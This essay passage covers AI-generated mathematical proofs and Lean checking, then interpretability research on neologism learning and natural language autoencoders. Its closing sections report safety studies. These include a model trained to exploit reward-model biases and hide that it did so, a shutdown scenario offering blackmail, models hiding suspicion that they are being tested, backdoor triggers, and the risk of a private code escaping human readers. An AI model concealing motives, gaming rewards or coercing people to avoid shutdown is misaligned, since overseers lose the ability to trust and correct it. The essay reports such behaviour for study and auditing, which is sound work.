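The mathematician Terence Tao calls the work that remains *proof digestion*. McBurnett quotes a summer 2026 lecture in which Tao used the term for explaining, refereeing, publishing and *canonicalizing* a proof. Canonicalizing means finding the right proof of a result to replace the first one found, and Tao considers it the most valuable step. He argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digestion, because proofs are about to become abundant.

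On the day of Alpöge's release, Tao (2026) listed three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ordered by how well people understood them. All three relied heavily on AI. Two show that the equations for a moving fluid can break down even when the fluid starts out moving smoothly and no outside force acts on it. One covers fluids without friction (the Euler equations), and the other covers fluids with friction (the Navier–Stokes equations).

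| Result | What people could read on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Breakdown of the Euler equations | A human-readable proof, along with a Lean version |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations | A paper with a clear strategy that still needed proper writing up, along with a Lean version |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean code only |

Tao found the strategy of the Navier–Stokes proof clear, partly because specialists had expected it. The proof starts with an approximate solution, built by computer, that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then shows that an exact solution lies close by. Nobody had a similarly clear picture of the Riemann proof's strategy. Tao expected that people would need some time to digest it, but saw an advantage in having a human author who could answer questions.

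Another AI proof from November was much easier to understand. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, in the theory of quantum computing, implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. A research system from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, who proposed it with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

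AI found both proofs and Lean verified both, so neither fact explains why people understand only one of them. The most likely explanation is that the Riemann proof requires an expert to take in much more. Specialists worked through the quantum proof within weeks. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, which no one could read in that time, and few people, if any, know every branch of number theory it uses.

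The order in which mathematicians publish proofs and explanations may also matter. In September, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, observed that authors had started using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form others could follow. This rewards speed and delays the explanation. That same month, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that an AI solution could spoil a problem as a source of further progress, and gave the Navier–Stokes problem as his example. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how far they can rely on the equations, so the problem was valuable mainly for the ideas people would develop while solving it.

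### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

People can learn a proof from a readable paper and rely on the accompanying Lean code to verify it, but only if the two contain the same argument. When OpenAI announced its own Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, it released a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

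The mismatch can arise because an AI system translates the written argument into Lean, a process called *autoformalisation*, and Lean checks only the translation. Suppose a paper claims that 91 is not prime because it ends in 1, which is a bad reason, since 31 also ends in 1 and is prime. An AI system translating the paper might instead use the fact that 91 = 7 × 13. Lean would accept this proof, and the theorem would be true, but a student who learned the argument from the paper would have learned something false.

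Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation. They rank the task as harder than the *halting problem* (predicting whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve in every case. A result like this is about the worst case, so a careful person can still compare a particular paper with its code, but nobody should expect a program that does this reliably for every paper.

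Sometimes even the theorems in a paper and its Lean code differ. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Buzzard counted 290 results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and seems to have released some of the code before it was finished. Still, a reader who saw "Lean" beside the paper could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

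As Torres notes, Alpöge's release had no written proof that could disagree with the code. Each new explanation brings that problem back. Rubinstein's 265 pages are legible, but checking the code in Lean doesn't show that they are faithful to it. Naskręcki's links to the code and Adriazola's list of unproved steps help readers see where to look. Somebody still has to compare the explanations with the code, and the people best placed to do that already understand the proof.

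### Whether an unread proof is worth having

In September, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) asked in *After Math* whether mathematics was close to being "solved" in the way many people say chess and Go have been. After Alpöge's announcement, they returned to the question in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof has traditionally been something people can understand, share and gain insight from, and that no one can do any of these things with the new AI proofs.

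Part of their argument is that with an ordinary proof, a mathematician can in principle check the claim without trusting anyone else. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, raises a similar worry in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know that they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

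The argument from trust seems weaker than the one from insight. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check on Alpöge's proof with any of several checkers, instead of taking another person's word for it. Mathematicians also rely on human proofs that they will never read, such as the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which ran to well over 10,000 journal pages.

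Being readable doesn't make a proof correct, either. On the same day as Alpöge's release, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading the draft for months, but readers using AI models reported problems within hours of its posting. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents then translated the draft into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

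Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and then led the project to check the proof by computer after referees could not certify every detail. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be very valuable even if nobody had read it. It would establish the thousands of results that assume the hypothesis, and an explanation of why the hypothesis holds would not make them any more certain.

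An unread proof can also lead to further theorems. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended Alpöge's method to versions of the hypothesis for whole families of other number systems, though its proof still depends on three published theorems. This partly answers the worry that such proofs won't lead to new results. But if AI systems also extend the proofs, mathematics can advance for a long time without people understanding any more than they did before.

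In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, writes that proofs were always a stand-in for the real goal, human understanding. He doesn't call the new proofs empty, but he argues that proofs stop being a good stand-in when a machine can produce them without that understanding. He proposes academic credit for "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit mathematicians have received for solving open problems, which would make explaining an existing proof a recognised job.

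People can do that job only if the Riemann proof has a comprehensible version. Stan Letovsky, who studied how programmers make sense of code, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) that an opaque AI proof may have equivalents that are shorter and easier to understand. Letovsky would search for them by compressing the proof. If the same pattern of steps appears a hundred times, it can be named, proved once and then cited. Steps already in a shared library don't add to the proof's length.

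The rewrite by Sernau and colleagues supports this, since it removed more than 98% of the lines within days. But length is only part of the difficulty. The proof about odd numbers is two lines long, and the drawing with dots still explains more. Compression may also produce useful definitions that nobody understands intuitively yet, which people would then have to learn, as the grandmasters had to learn AlphaZero's concepts.

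AI could help with teaching as well as compression. McBurnett cites an essay by Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT, who imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-made proofs into a form people can use, with mathematicians as interpreters. Tao is more cautious. He calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial points and hurries past the interesting ones. The opening of Claude's prose version is a fair example of this. According to Torres's summary, Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in a proof that took six weeks to find. The SmartVault argument assumed this kind of gap between what training can discover and what people have time to learn.

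The Clay Mathematics Institute will wait before deciding whether to award its $1 million prize for solving the problem. The prize rules date from before AI could write proofs. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, says that the principles behind the rules still hold and that they concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. The institute called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance and expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous.

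## Inventing words for a model's concepts

Letovsky proposes making opaque proofs easier to follow by naming their recurring patterns. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a position paper by Hewitt and colleagues, proposes naming the concepts inside AI systems too. It calls for *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people want to learn and for human concepts that they want machines to learn. The same researchers later added such words to a language model and asked it what they meant.

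### The argument for new words

A familiar word can mislead people about a machine's concept. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", whose value was a fairly good indicator of whether a text was positive or negative. People can easily assume from the label that the neuron responds to what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write *sentiment_M*, with M for machine, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has worked out.

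A useful word has the right level of detail. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed, like a word for one particular arrangement of chairs. The word "thing" is too general, because it applies to everything and so conveys almost no information. Hewitt and colleagues compare it to testing only a network's outputs. Saying that AlphaZero will sacrifice material for a better position is also too general, because it does little to help people control the program or know when to trust it. Successful new words such as "doomscroll" and "vibe" fall between these extremes, though "doomscroll" is much more precise.

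Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept, but point out that the description could be long and cumbersome. They ask the reader to imagine having no word for "house" and describing one every time. Short words also combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". These points address a possible objection that English already has all the words anyone needs, since people often learn something new by combining old words into a longer description, and perhaps nobody can understand a concept that nobody can describe.

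This reply accepts that a description always exists, which would mean that existing vocabulary can express machine concepts and new words only save effort. They may save a lot of effort, since nobody could follow a proof that repeated every definition in full. The chess trial suggests a better reply to the claim that people can't understand what they can't describe, because one grandmaster seemed to begin learning a concept that nobody had managed to define. A new word could refer to such a concept while people were still learning it, although the word alone would not teach it to them. Hewitt and colleagues also distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it.

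### Adding one word to a model

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, describe how to add a word and test the method on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. *Neologism learning* adds one entry to the table in which the model looks up the first list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*:

1. **Freeze the model.** The researchers fix all of its existing weights.
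2. **Add a word.** They create a new token, written here as ~concept, and copy its first embedding from an ordinary word such as "single".
3. **Collect pairs of answers.** They take a question, add "Give me a ~concept answer", and pair it with a preferred answer that shows the concept and a rejected answer typical of the model's normal behaviour.
4. **Train the embedding.** Gradient descent changes only the numbers for the new word, so that the preferred answers become more likely and the rejected ones less so.

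The model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt leaves the new word out. In simple form, the training looks for the embedding w that gives the lowest average loss over all the examples:

minimise over w: average of L(question, preferred answer, rejected answer)

L = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc)

- **c** measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, as a difference between logarithms. It is negative if the answer has become less likely.
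- **r** measures the same change for the rejected answer.
- **σ** turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with larger numbers closer to 1.
- **β** is a constant, which the position paper set to 0.2.

Before training, c and r are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If c rises to 10 and r falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.18. The second term of the formula addresses a problem from early experiments, in which both answers became less likely and the model's writing deteriorated badly. If c fell to −10 and r to −25, the first term would be as small as in the previous example, because the gap between c and r would still be 15, but the second term would raise the total loss to 2.18.

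Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate word for each of seven concepts. They used 700 questions with three samples each, which gave 2,100 training examples per concept. A stronger language model wrote the preferred answers, following instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." The researchers then tested each word on 100 other questions and calculated how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples it closed:

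gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) ÷ (training examples' score − normal score)

Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged 1.9 sentences, which closed 98% of the gap.

### Asking the model what the word means

Gemma's training included no definitions of these words, but the model could sometimes describe what they meant. When asked about the word for wrong answers, it wrote that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Hewitt and colleagues call this *self-verbalization*. It uses ordinary questions and answers, unlike methods that translate a model's activations directly into text.

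A model can easily produce a description that has nothing to do with the new word, so the researchers checked each one by *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model's behaviour changed in the same way. They tried single-word synonyms, which fit into "Give me a … answer", and long descriptions. For the long ones, Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction.

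| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Overusing the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| **Average** | **92%** | **83%** | **25%** |

A figure above 100% means Gemma went further than the training examples. For instance, its short answers averaged 54 words, while the examples averaged 90.

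The new words clearly work as instructions. The synonyms are much weaker than even their average suggests, because much of that average comes from one synonym, "statement", for the single-sentence concept. Without that concept, the average falls to 15%. Many of the synonyms also seem to describe the word the embedding started from instead of the concept it learned. The new word for wrong answers started as "single", and Gemma gave "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro" as synonyms. The new word for the overuse of "like" also started as "single", and Gemma gave "solitary", "lone" and "isolated".

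*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports the same problem in a model that finds objects in images. When asked directly about its learned tokens, the model tended to describe the ordinary token they had started from, usually a blank space. It produced a useful prompt when it instead described the objects it was looking for and then summarised those descriptions. But only 0.3 of that prompt's detection score of 12.5 came from the learned tokens, and the rest came from describing and summarising.

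A similar doubt applies to the 83% for Gemma's long descriptions. When Gemma answered questions about the flattery word, it flattered the questioner, whatever it said about the word itself. One answer wrongly described flattery responses as "almost robotic" and overly formal, while another called the questioner brilliant. Gemini read all twelve answers, so it could work out the concept from Gemma's behaviour even when Gemma's description was mistaken. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma repeated constantly in its answers. The 83% therefore measures how much Gemini could learn from the whole conversation, and Gemma's knowledge of its own words may be worse than the figure suggests.

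The highest score in the table, 127%, shows that plug-in evaluation can only be as precise as the measure of behaviour it uses. The stronger model had written training examples that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. The long description tells a model to give a randomly chosen word, a string of random characters or a refusal to engage. The language model that graded the results rated random characters as more wrong than the training examples. A person who relied on the description would expect gibberish from a model that had learned to give false answers.

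### "Give me a lack answer"

Hewitt and colleagues found their most surprising description by accident, when they asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Its reply defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack" and "absence" among the synonyms. The Greek origin was a *confabulation*, a specific but false claim that may sound plausible. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, the researchers at first thought "lack" was a failure too.

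They still tried adding "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers as one-word sentences, followed by "Repeat." The phrase also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that affects a model in much the same way as the new word but that people would see as unrelated to it. The blog post argues that "lack" describes the learned concept better than "single-sentence" does, because Gemma's answers are less terse in tone when it is explicitly asked for one sentence. If so, the new word came to mean more than the researchers intended. Training rewards any feature that distinguishes the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the preferred answers were terse in tone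 as well as short.

It is harder to tell how special "lack" is. Other odd requests, such as "a text answer" and "an assertion answer", also shortened Gemma's answers, to 17.7 and 13.1 sentences. "A record answer" had almost no effect, at 42.8, so the oddness of the request can't be the whole explanation. A fair comparison would need dozens of nouns that Gemma had not suggested. Google developed both models, so other companies' models may not respond to "lack" in the same way.

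Even so, "lack" shows that a word can have the right effect on a model while giving people the wrong idea of what the model will do. Conversely, Gemma's synonyms for the long-answer word included "lengthy" and "extensive", which readers would accept as descriptions of a long answer but which closed only 13% and 11% of the gap.

Plug-in evaluation can show that a description has no effect on the model, but not that people misread it, because no person takes part in the test. Two AI systems could in principle exchange an instruction in ordinary English that a person reading it would misunderstand. To rule out such misreadings, researchers would have to show people the description and ask them to predict the model's answers, as Kim and colleagues proposed for agentic interpretability.

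### Newer models and their descriptions

Later work gives less reason to trust self-verbalization. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, trained words for several kinds of bad behaviour in three larger models, hoping to tie the behaviour to a label that users could not type. One word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. They initialized its embedding from that of "thing", then asked each model 90 times for a one-word meaning or synonym.

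| Model | Most common answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | imbalance (24), slight (6), risky (4), wrong (4), careless (3), negligence (3) |
| Gemma-4-31B | understand (30), lied (19), succeed (14), lie (4), occurred (3) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | entity (20), object (16), thing (8), unknown (7), meta (6) |

Only Qwen gave answers that have much to do with recklessness, and only a few of its answers do. OLMo's answers are close to the starting word. Although the models couldn't describe the concept, all three had learned to recognise it. When shown pieces of advice, they could tell which ones fitted the word at least 93% of the time.

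Africa and Holmes had trained models to apply a new word to texts by adding questions such as whether a given text contained the concept. In a pilot study on smaller models, they also tried the 2025 format, which uses only requests for "a ~concept answer". With that format, the models failed 11 of 12 tests of whether they could apply the word to new texts. A word trained this way may get the model to produce a certain kind of answer without giving people a name they can use to discuss the concept with it.

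Other new words have ended up close to existing ones. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) found that the nearest vocabulary entry to a learned token that makes a model answer in French was the word "French". A token for combining instructions was far from every readable word, but its training was designed to push it away from the other learned tokens.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to give a special token a meaning from scratch. They trained a 120-billion-weight model on about 300 million tokens of documents that described the special token as marking a setting where AI systems may misbehave. They hoped the model would then confine bad behaviour to that setting. This worked in part, but prompts with similar wording also brought the behaviour back when the token was absent. Starting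 without associations therefore does not keep a new word's meaning separate from the rest of the language. An instruction in plain English worked better overall.

### Combining three words

Hewitt and Tafjord's group also tested whether new words combine as ordinary words do. They trained three new words together, for answers that were *short*, *numerical* (containing more digits) and *likely*. An answer counts as likely if Gemini, a stronger model than Gemma, gives it a clearly higher probability than it gives a reference answer to the same question. The three goals are in tension, since a shorter answer has less room for numbers.

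For comparison, the researchers put five examples of each request into Gemma's prompt without training the model. They scored each combination of concepts by the harmonic mean of the concepts' success rates, an average that is low if any one rate is low.

| Request | Five examples in the prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
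| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Examples alone were enough for "short" and "numerical", which people can define in a few words. The new words helped with "likely", which is hard to learn from five examples because the text of an answer doesn't clearly show it. With all three words, 39% of the answers were short, 47% numerical and 67% likely. Each rate covers only one property, so at most 39% of the answers had all three.

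The advantage of the new words may depend on training them together. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on another model, Mistral 7B, with one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The child-friendly word closed 69.2% of the gap when used alone, but 23.4% when used with the other word. Hewitt and colleagues raised the average for pairs of words from 52% to 76% by training each word for longer and on many different phrasings. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) reports that words for separate skills can combine without further training, but it tested skills that are easy to define and describes their training as unstable.

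### Words for concepts that people did not choose

The sceptic is right that concepts like the seven in the main experiment don't need new words. People chose all seven and described them in English to produce the training data. Park and colleagues tested directly whether English was enough by giving Mistral the plain English instructions they had used to create their examples. For short answers, the instructions closed 94.8% of the gap and the new words closed 95.5%. For child-friendly answers, the figures were 85.7% and 69.2%.

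With familiar concepts, researchers know the right answer and can tell when a description is wrong. But testing these concepts doesn't show whether the method can help people understand M − H, the concepts that only machines have. "Likely" is closer to such a concept, since people have no word for what Gemini assigns a high probability. Hewitt and colleagues tested how well this word controlled Gemma, but not whether Gemma could explain it to a person.

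The position paper had tried a small experiment in that direction with a model's own concept of a good answer. Hewitt and colleagues had an early Gemma model write seven answers to each question and rate each one from 1 to 5. They then trained a new word, *good_M*, using the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and the lowest-rated as the rejected one. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 when they asked for "extremely good_M" answers and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good_M" answers. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was not good_M, Gemma refused, responding that it could not provide unsafe recipes.

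People can learn something about the model's standards from that refusal, because the obvious response would have been a poor recipe. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest ratings, so the word seems to have captured part of what Gemma rated highly or poorly. The result is a first sign that a word can carry a concept from a machine to people, but the difference of 0.6 points is modest, and the researchers could see the same pattern in the ratings without the word.

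For a more demanding test, researchers could start with a concept nobody can name, such as one of the directions found in AlphaZero. They could train a word on examples that differ in that direction, collect the model's description of the word, and see whether it helps people recognise new examples. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that nobody knows when self-verbalization works, and leaves open whether it is less likely to work for concepts that do not affect a model's choice of words. Many of the concepts people most need explained may be of this kind.

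## Translating activations into sentences

When researchers asked Gemma about words it had learned, it often described the wrong word. Translating a model's activations directly avoids the need to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a language model to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They published the method in May 2026 at Anthropic, which has used it to examine new versions of Claude before release.

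Nobody knows what an activation means, so the researchers can't check a translation against a correct answer. Instead, they test whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the English text alone. If it can, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

### A round trip through English

An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower form. In a *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, the narrower form is a short piece of English. The NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study, the *target*:

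1. **Record.** The target reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, often about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. **Describe.** The *verbalizer* receives a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and software replaces that token's embedding with the recorded activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.
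3. **Rebuild.** The *reconstructor* reads only those snippets and produces a list of numbers as long as the original.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two lists:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(z) is the activation the reconstructor produces from that description. Gradient descent trains the reconstructor directly to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbalizer produces words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns through reinforcement learning, with a description scoring higher when R(z) is closer to h.

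Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The average activation is h̄, so the second part of the formula compares the NLA with a reconstructor that ignores the description and always guesses the average. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and guessing the average gives 0. Suppose there are only two activations, each with two numbers, and their average is (0, 0):

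| Original | Rebuilt | Squared error | Squared error of guessing (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 10 |
| (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) | 4 | 10 |
| **Average** | | **3** | **10** |

The FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Because FVE is calculated from squared errors, the typical error is still about 55% (√0.3) of the error from guessing the average, which is more than an FVE of 0.7 might seem to imply.

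The FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after an initial stage of training, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training for the three Claude models in the study. Each doubling of the number of training steps raises it by about the same amount. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

A high FVE doesn't mean the description explains anything. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When they gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, it reached an FVE of 0.64.

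### Why the descriptions stay readable

The training objective doesn't require the text to be readable by people. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, as Milli and colleagues' teacher and student networks did when trained together. The verbalizer could also copy the text the target had just processed, which would help the reconstructor but wouldn't show people how the target had interpreted that text.

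In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added a *warm start*, a stage of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to be "thinking about" to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

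The warm start gives both parts a shared language that people can read. But Claude wrote the summaries without seeing the activations, so they are guesses about what the target represents, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases. The style of the summaries also persists through the rest of training.

A penalty then discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the way it wrote after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe this as trading better reconstruction against staying close to the initial style. The penalty uses a standard measure called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

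drift = sum over possible next tokens of p_new × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

Suppose that after the warm start, the verbalizer gives "poem" a 50% chance of coming next, and training raises this to 90%. If the other tokens keep their relative chances, the drift is 0.37. If training instead raises a meaningless string from 0.1% to 90%, the drift is 5.89, or 16 times as much. The verbalizer can still write gibberish, but only if the gibberish improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty.

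The researchers looked for a private code by rewriting finished descriptions and measuring the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the exact wording seems to carry little hidden information. But the descriptions sometimes quote the original text, and their writing gets steadily worse during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think a private code would probably emerge with enough training.

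### Concepts that have no word

The same penalty makes it hard for the verbalizer to invent words, because an invented word would be very unlikely after the warm start. Readers also would not know what the word meant. So if the target uses a concept with no human word, the verbalizer has to describe it in existing words.

Existing words may be enough to describe many machine concepts. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies, such as "king is to man as queen is to woman", and found that NLAs translate activations compositionally. An NLA might therefore be able to describe a machine-only concept that is a new combination of familiar ideas. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a different method that also depends on existing words, ranking candidate phrases by how well they match an activation.

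A concept that is not such a combination is harder to describe. The verbalizer could still identify it, for instance by listing situations in which it occurs, but Šekrst and Geld show that identifying a concept may explain little about it. When a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it represents Texas as a step toward answering "Austin". "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the second helps a reader see why Texas came up. Similarly, a description could identify a machine-only concept well enough for the reconstructor without helping people understand it. Such a description might still help researchers collect examples of the concept for people to study.

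Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other tools can detect it. NLAs fail to recover 20–40% of the variance, and the FVE can't show whether this part includes machine-only concepts or is unimportant detail.

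Bazzani and Mossing tested something close to this question. They chose facts that would help Qwen predict a text but that it might report badly: a blogger's age group, the period when a book was written and an essay writer's native language. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the NLA's descriptions than from the text itself. An NLA can therefore reveal information that the target cannot report, but people already have words for age, period and language. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better than Qwen when it read the text directly.

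### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

To test whether the descriptions relate to the target's behaviour, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

They edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a direction, d. They then added this direction to Claude's activation at the line break:

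new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × d ÷ ‖d‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were garbled, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The result shows that the description contains something that affects the rhyme, but it doesn't show that Claude had a plan. Adding "mouse" to the description may just have made Claude more likely to write "mouse". The researchers tried to rule this out with a second experiment, in which the user asked for an odd number while a formula elsewhere in the prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions and steered Claude accordingly, it gave odd numbers more often than when they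 steered it in a random direction.

This is better evidence because the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the effect depends on small details of the prompt, and it does not seem to replicate through Claude's public interface. Šekrst and Geld add that the edit may have worked like a new instruction, so the result doesn't show that the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

### Tracing Russian replies to their source

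An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka, but the word "vodka" doesn't appear to have caused the switch. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

The researchers examined five conversations, in each of which Claude switched to a different language. In all five, the descriptions referred to that language well before Claude used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. Claude seemed fixated on what the user's native language really was. The researchers guessed that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply that someone had forgotten to translate. They then found examples like this in the data.

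This is the most convincing of the case studies because the training data is a completely different kind of evidence from the NLA's descriptions, and the guess could easily have been wrong.

### An auditing game

In a harder test, researchers looked for a deliberately hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly shared by *reward models*, which score answers during reinforcement learning. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave those recipes higher scores.

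The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question Haiku and use tools. It won if it discovered that Haiku had learned that its odd habits exploited biases in reward models. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without seeing Haiku's training data, while those without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

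The improvement is at least fourfold, but even with an NLA, at least 85% of the audits failed. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found activity related to these biases. NLAs for a later layer detected specific biases but not the idea of a reward model, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. When auditors could search the documents about the Oxford study, the NLA did not help.

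### Suspicions that a model does not mention

Anthropic also uses NLAs to check whether Claude recognises safety tests without saying so. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in normal use. In one simulated scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It did not, and its written reasoning never suggested that the scenario was a test. However, the NLA's description included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

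| Setting | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations that users shared for training | Under 1% |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got figures like these by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript if any of the descriptions referred to a test. The choice of 50 is arbitrary, so the percentages are useful for comparing settings but do not measure how often Claude suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA's descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than Claude openly expressed it, probably because most of the sampled tokens came from parts of the response where Claude did not express it.

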